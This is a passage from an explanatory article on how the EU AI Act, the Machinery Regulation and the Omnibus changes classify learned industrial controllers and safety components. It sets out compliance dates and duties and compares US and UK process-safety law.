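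A safety component still has to belong to a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the AI Act, such as those on pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product. An AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown could easily meet both conditions. A policy that a chemical company adds to its own column may not meet them, because the EU's pressure equipment law doesn't cover the assembly of equipment on site under the user's responsibility. For products that qualify, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

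If engineers use learning only to tune a PID loop, the running controller is probably outside the Act, because it calculates its output from a fixed formula and the Act covers systems that infer how to generate their outputs.

### When the plant becomes the provider

A plant that trains and installs its own policy is both provider and deployer. According to the European Commission, a plant that buys a policy can become its provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Engineers might make such a change of purpose by buying a steam optimiser and then relying on it to keep the pressure below a dangerous level.

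The original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will presumably include such a statement, which would leave the plant responsible for a network whose weaknesses the supplier knows better than the plant does.

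### Water, gas, heating and electricity

A controller can also be high-risk because of where it is used. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) sets out three conditions from the Commission's draft guidelines. The AI system must be intended as a safety component. It must serve road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity; chemical production is not included. The organisation using the system must also have been designated as a critical entity by its government.

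These duties start on 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which could affect municipal waterworks. A plant that installs a newly trained policy every few months would need to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

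The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, counts an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk. It does not give that classification to a system that forecasts demand to optimise an electricity grid, because other equipment handles the core safety functions.

In the examples, it also matters somewhat whether a system acts by itself, even though human involvement is supposed to make no difference. A system that warns grid operators of a possible outage is excluded, partly because it only adds to their options. Traffic signal control is included because a malfunction could cause collisions, although much of its purpose is to keep traffic moving. On this reasoning, a policy that directly operates a water network's pumps would be harder to exclude than one that advises an operator.

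| System | Probable status | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Steam optimiser on a chemical column with an independent SIS | Usually not high-risk | Does not apply |
| AI that triggers a shutdown in pressure equipment | High-risk if the equipment needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| AI pressure sensor in a critical entity's drinking-water network | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that stops a robot when a person enters its cell | High-risk, with duties set by machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

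### Machinery leaves the Act's direct rules

The robot cell is different because the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, but not to those in Section B. Robots, presses and packaging machines can still contain high-risk AI, but Article 14 no longer applies to it directly.

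The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and its requirements on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Article 26 is not among the provisions they must reflect, so the Commission doesn't have to carry over the employer's duty to assign oversight to competent people with authority. General workplace safety law still applies but is less specific.

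### Safety functions that keep learning

From 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, the Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess any safety component, or system built into machinery, that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensures a safety function. If a robot's policy only assembles parts, and a separate light curtain protects people, the policy does not need this assessment.

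The regulation also covers control systems that evolve and work with some autonomy, whether or not they perform a safety function. They must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. The manufacturer's risk assessment must consider how the machine's behaviour is expected to evolve.

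It is unclear whether the wording covers a frozen policy, which learned its behaviour but no longer changes. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives consider the wording's meaning unsettled. The *Joint industry position* adds that this uncertainty can affect a machine's basic design, because functional safety is deeply embedded in its architecture. Several industry associations asked to postpone the outside assessments until at least 24 months after the official guide had settled the matter. The ETUC opposed any delay, and the Omnibus did not include one.

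### The trade unions' objection

Ståhl and Romani object that nobody yet knows how fully the Machinery Regulation will incorporate the AI Act's safeguards. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, not create one.

Supporters of the change want to avoid duplicate rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component under the AI Act and for the complete machine. In its press release *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament also promises no overlapping rules for machinery. Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

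The unions answer the complaint about duplication well, because the AI Act already let manufacturers combine its risk and quality management with their existing procedures. Their warning of a two-year limbo is less convincing, because the Act's duties for AI in machinery had never taken effect and the Omnibus postponed the corresponding duties for other products to August 2028 too. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery workers will wait no longer than anyone else. The greater risk is that the new requirements will be late or weaker than the Act's, and EUROGIP also expects the result to depend on their exact content.

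### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, a chemical plant's learned controller falls under general process-safety law. The main federal rule is the Process Safety Management standard of 1992, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. The standard covers processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas, so it would probably cover a butadiene column like the one at Yokkaichi.

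The standard requires the employer to analyse the hazards, including human factors, and review the analysis at least every five years. Before changing the process technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must also examine the technical basis and safety effects of the change and train the operators affected. Installing a learned controller would normally count as such a change, and retraining one arguably would too. The standard doesn't mention AI or require anybody to approve individual control actions. OSHA can fine the employer for a violation but not the operator.

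In the United Kingdom, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer that is prosecuted has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Employees must take reasonable care, and directors can be guilty if an offence results from their consent or neglect. One accident could therefore lead to charges against an operator, a company and a director. Companies that run sites with large quantities of dangerous substances must also take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, applies this law to AI and expects a risk assessment wherever AI affects safety.

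Northern Ireland also follows EU law on machinery. In July 2026, its Department for the Economy (2026) said the new machinery requirements will have to reflect duties including risk management, technical documentation and reporting serious incidents.
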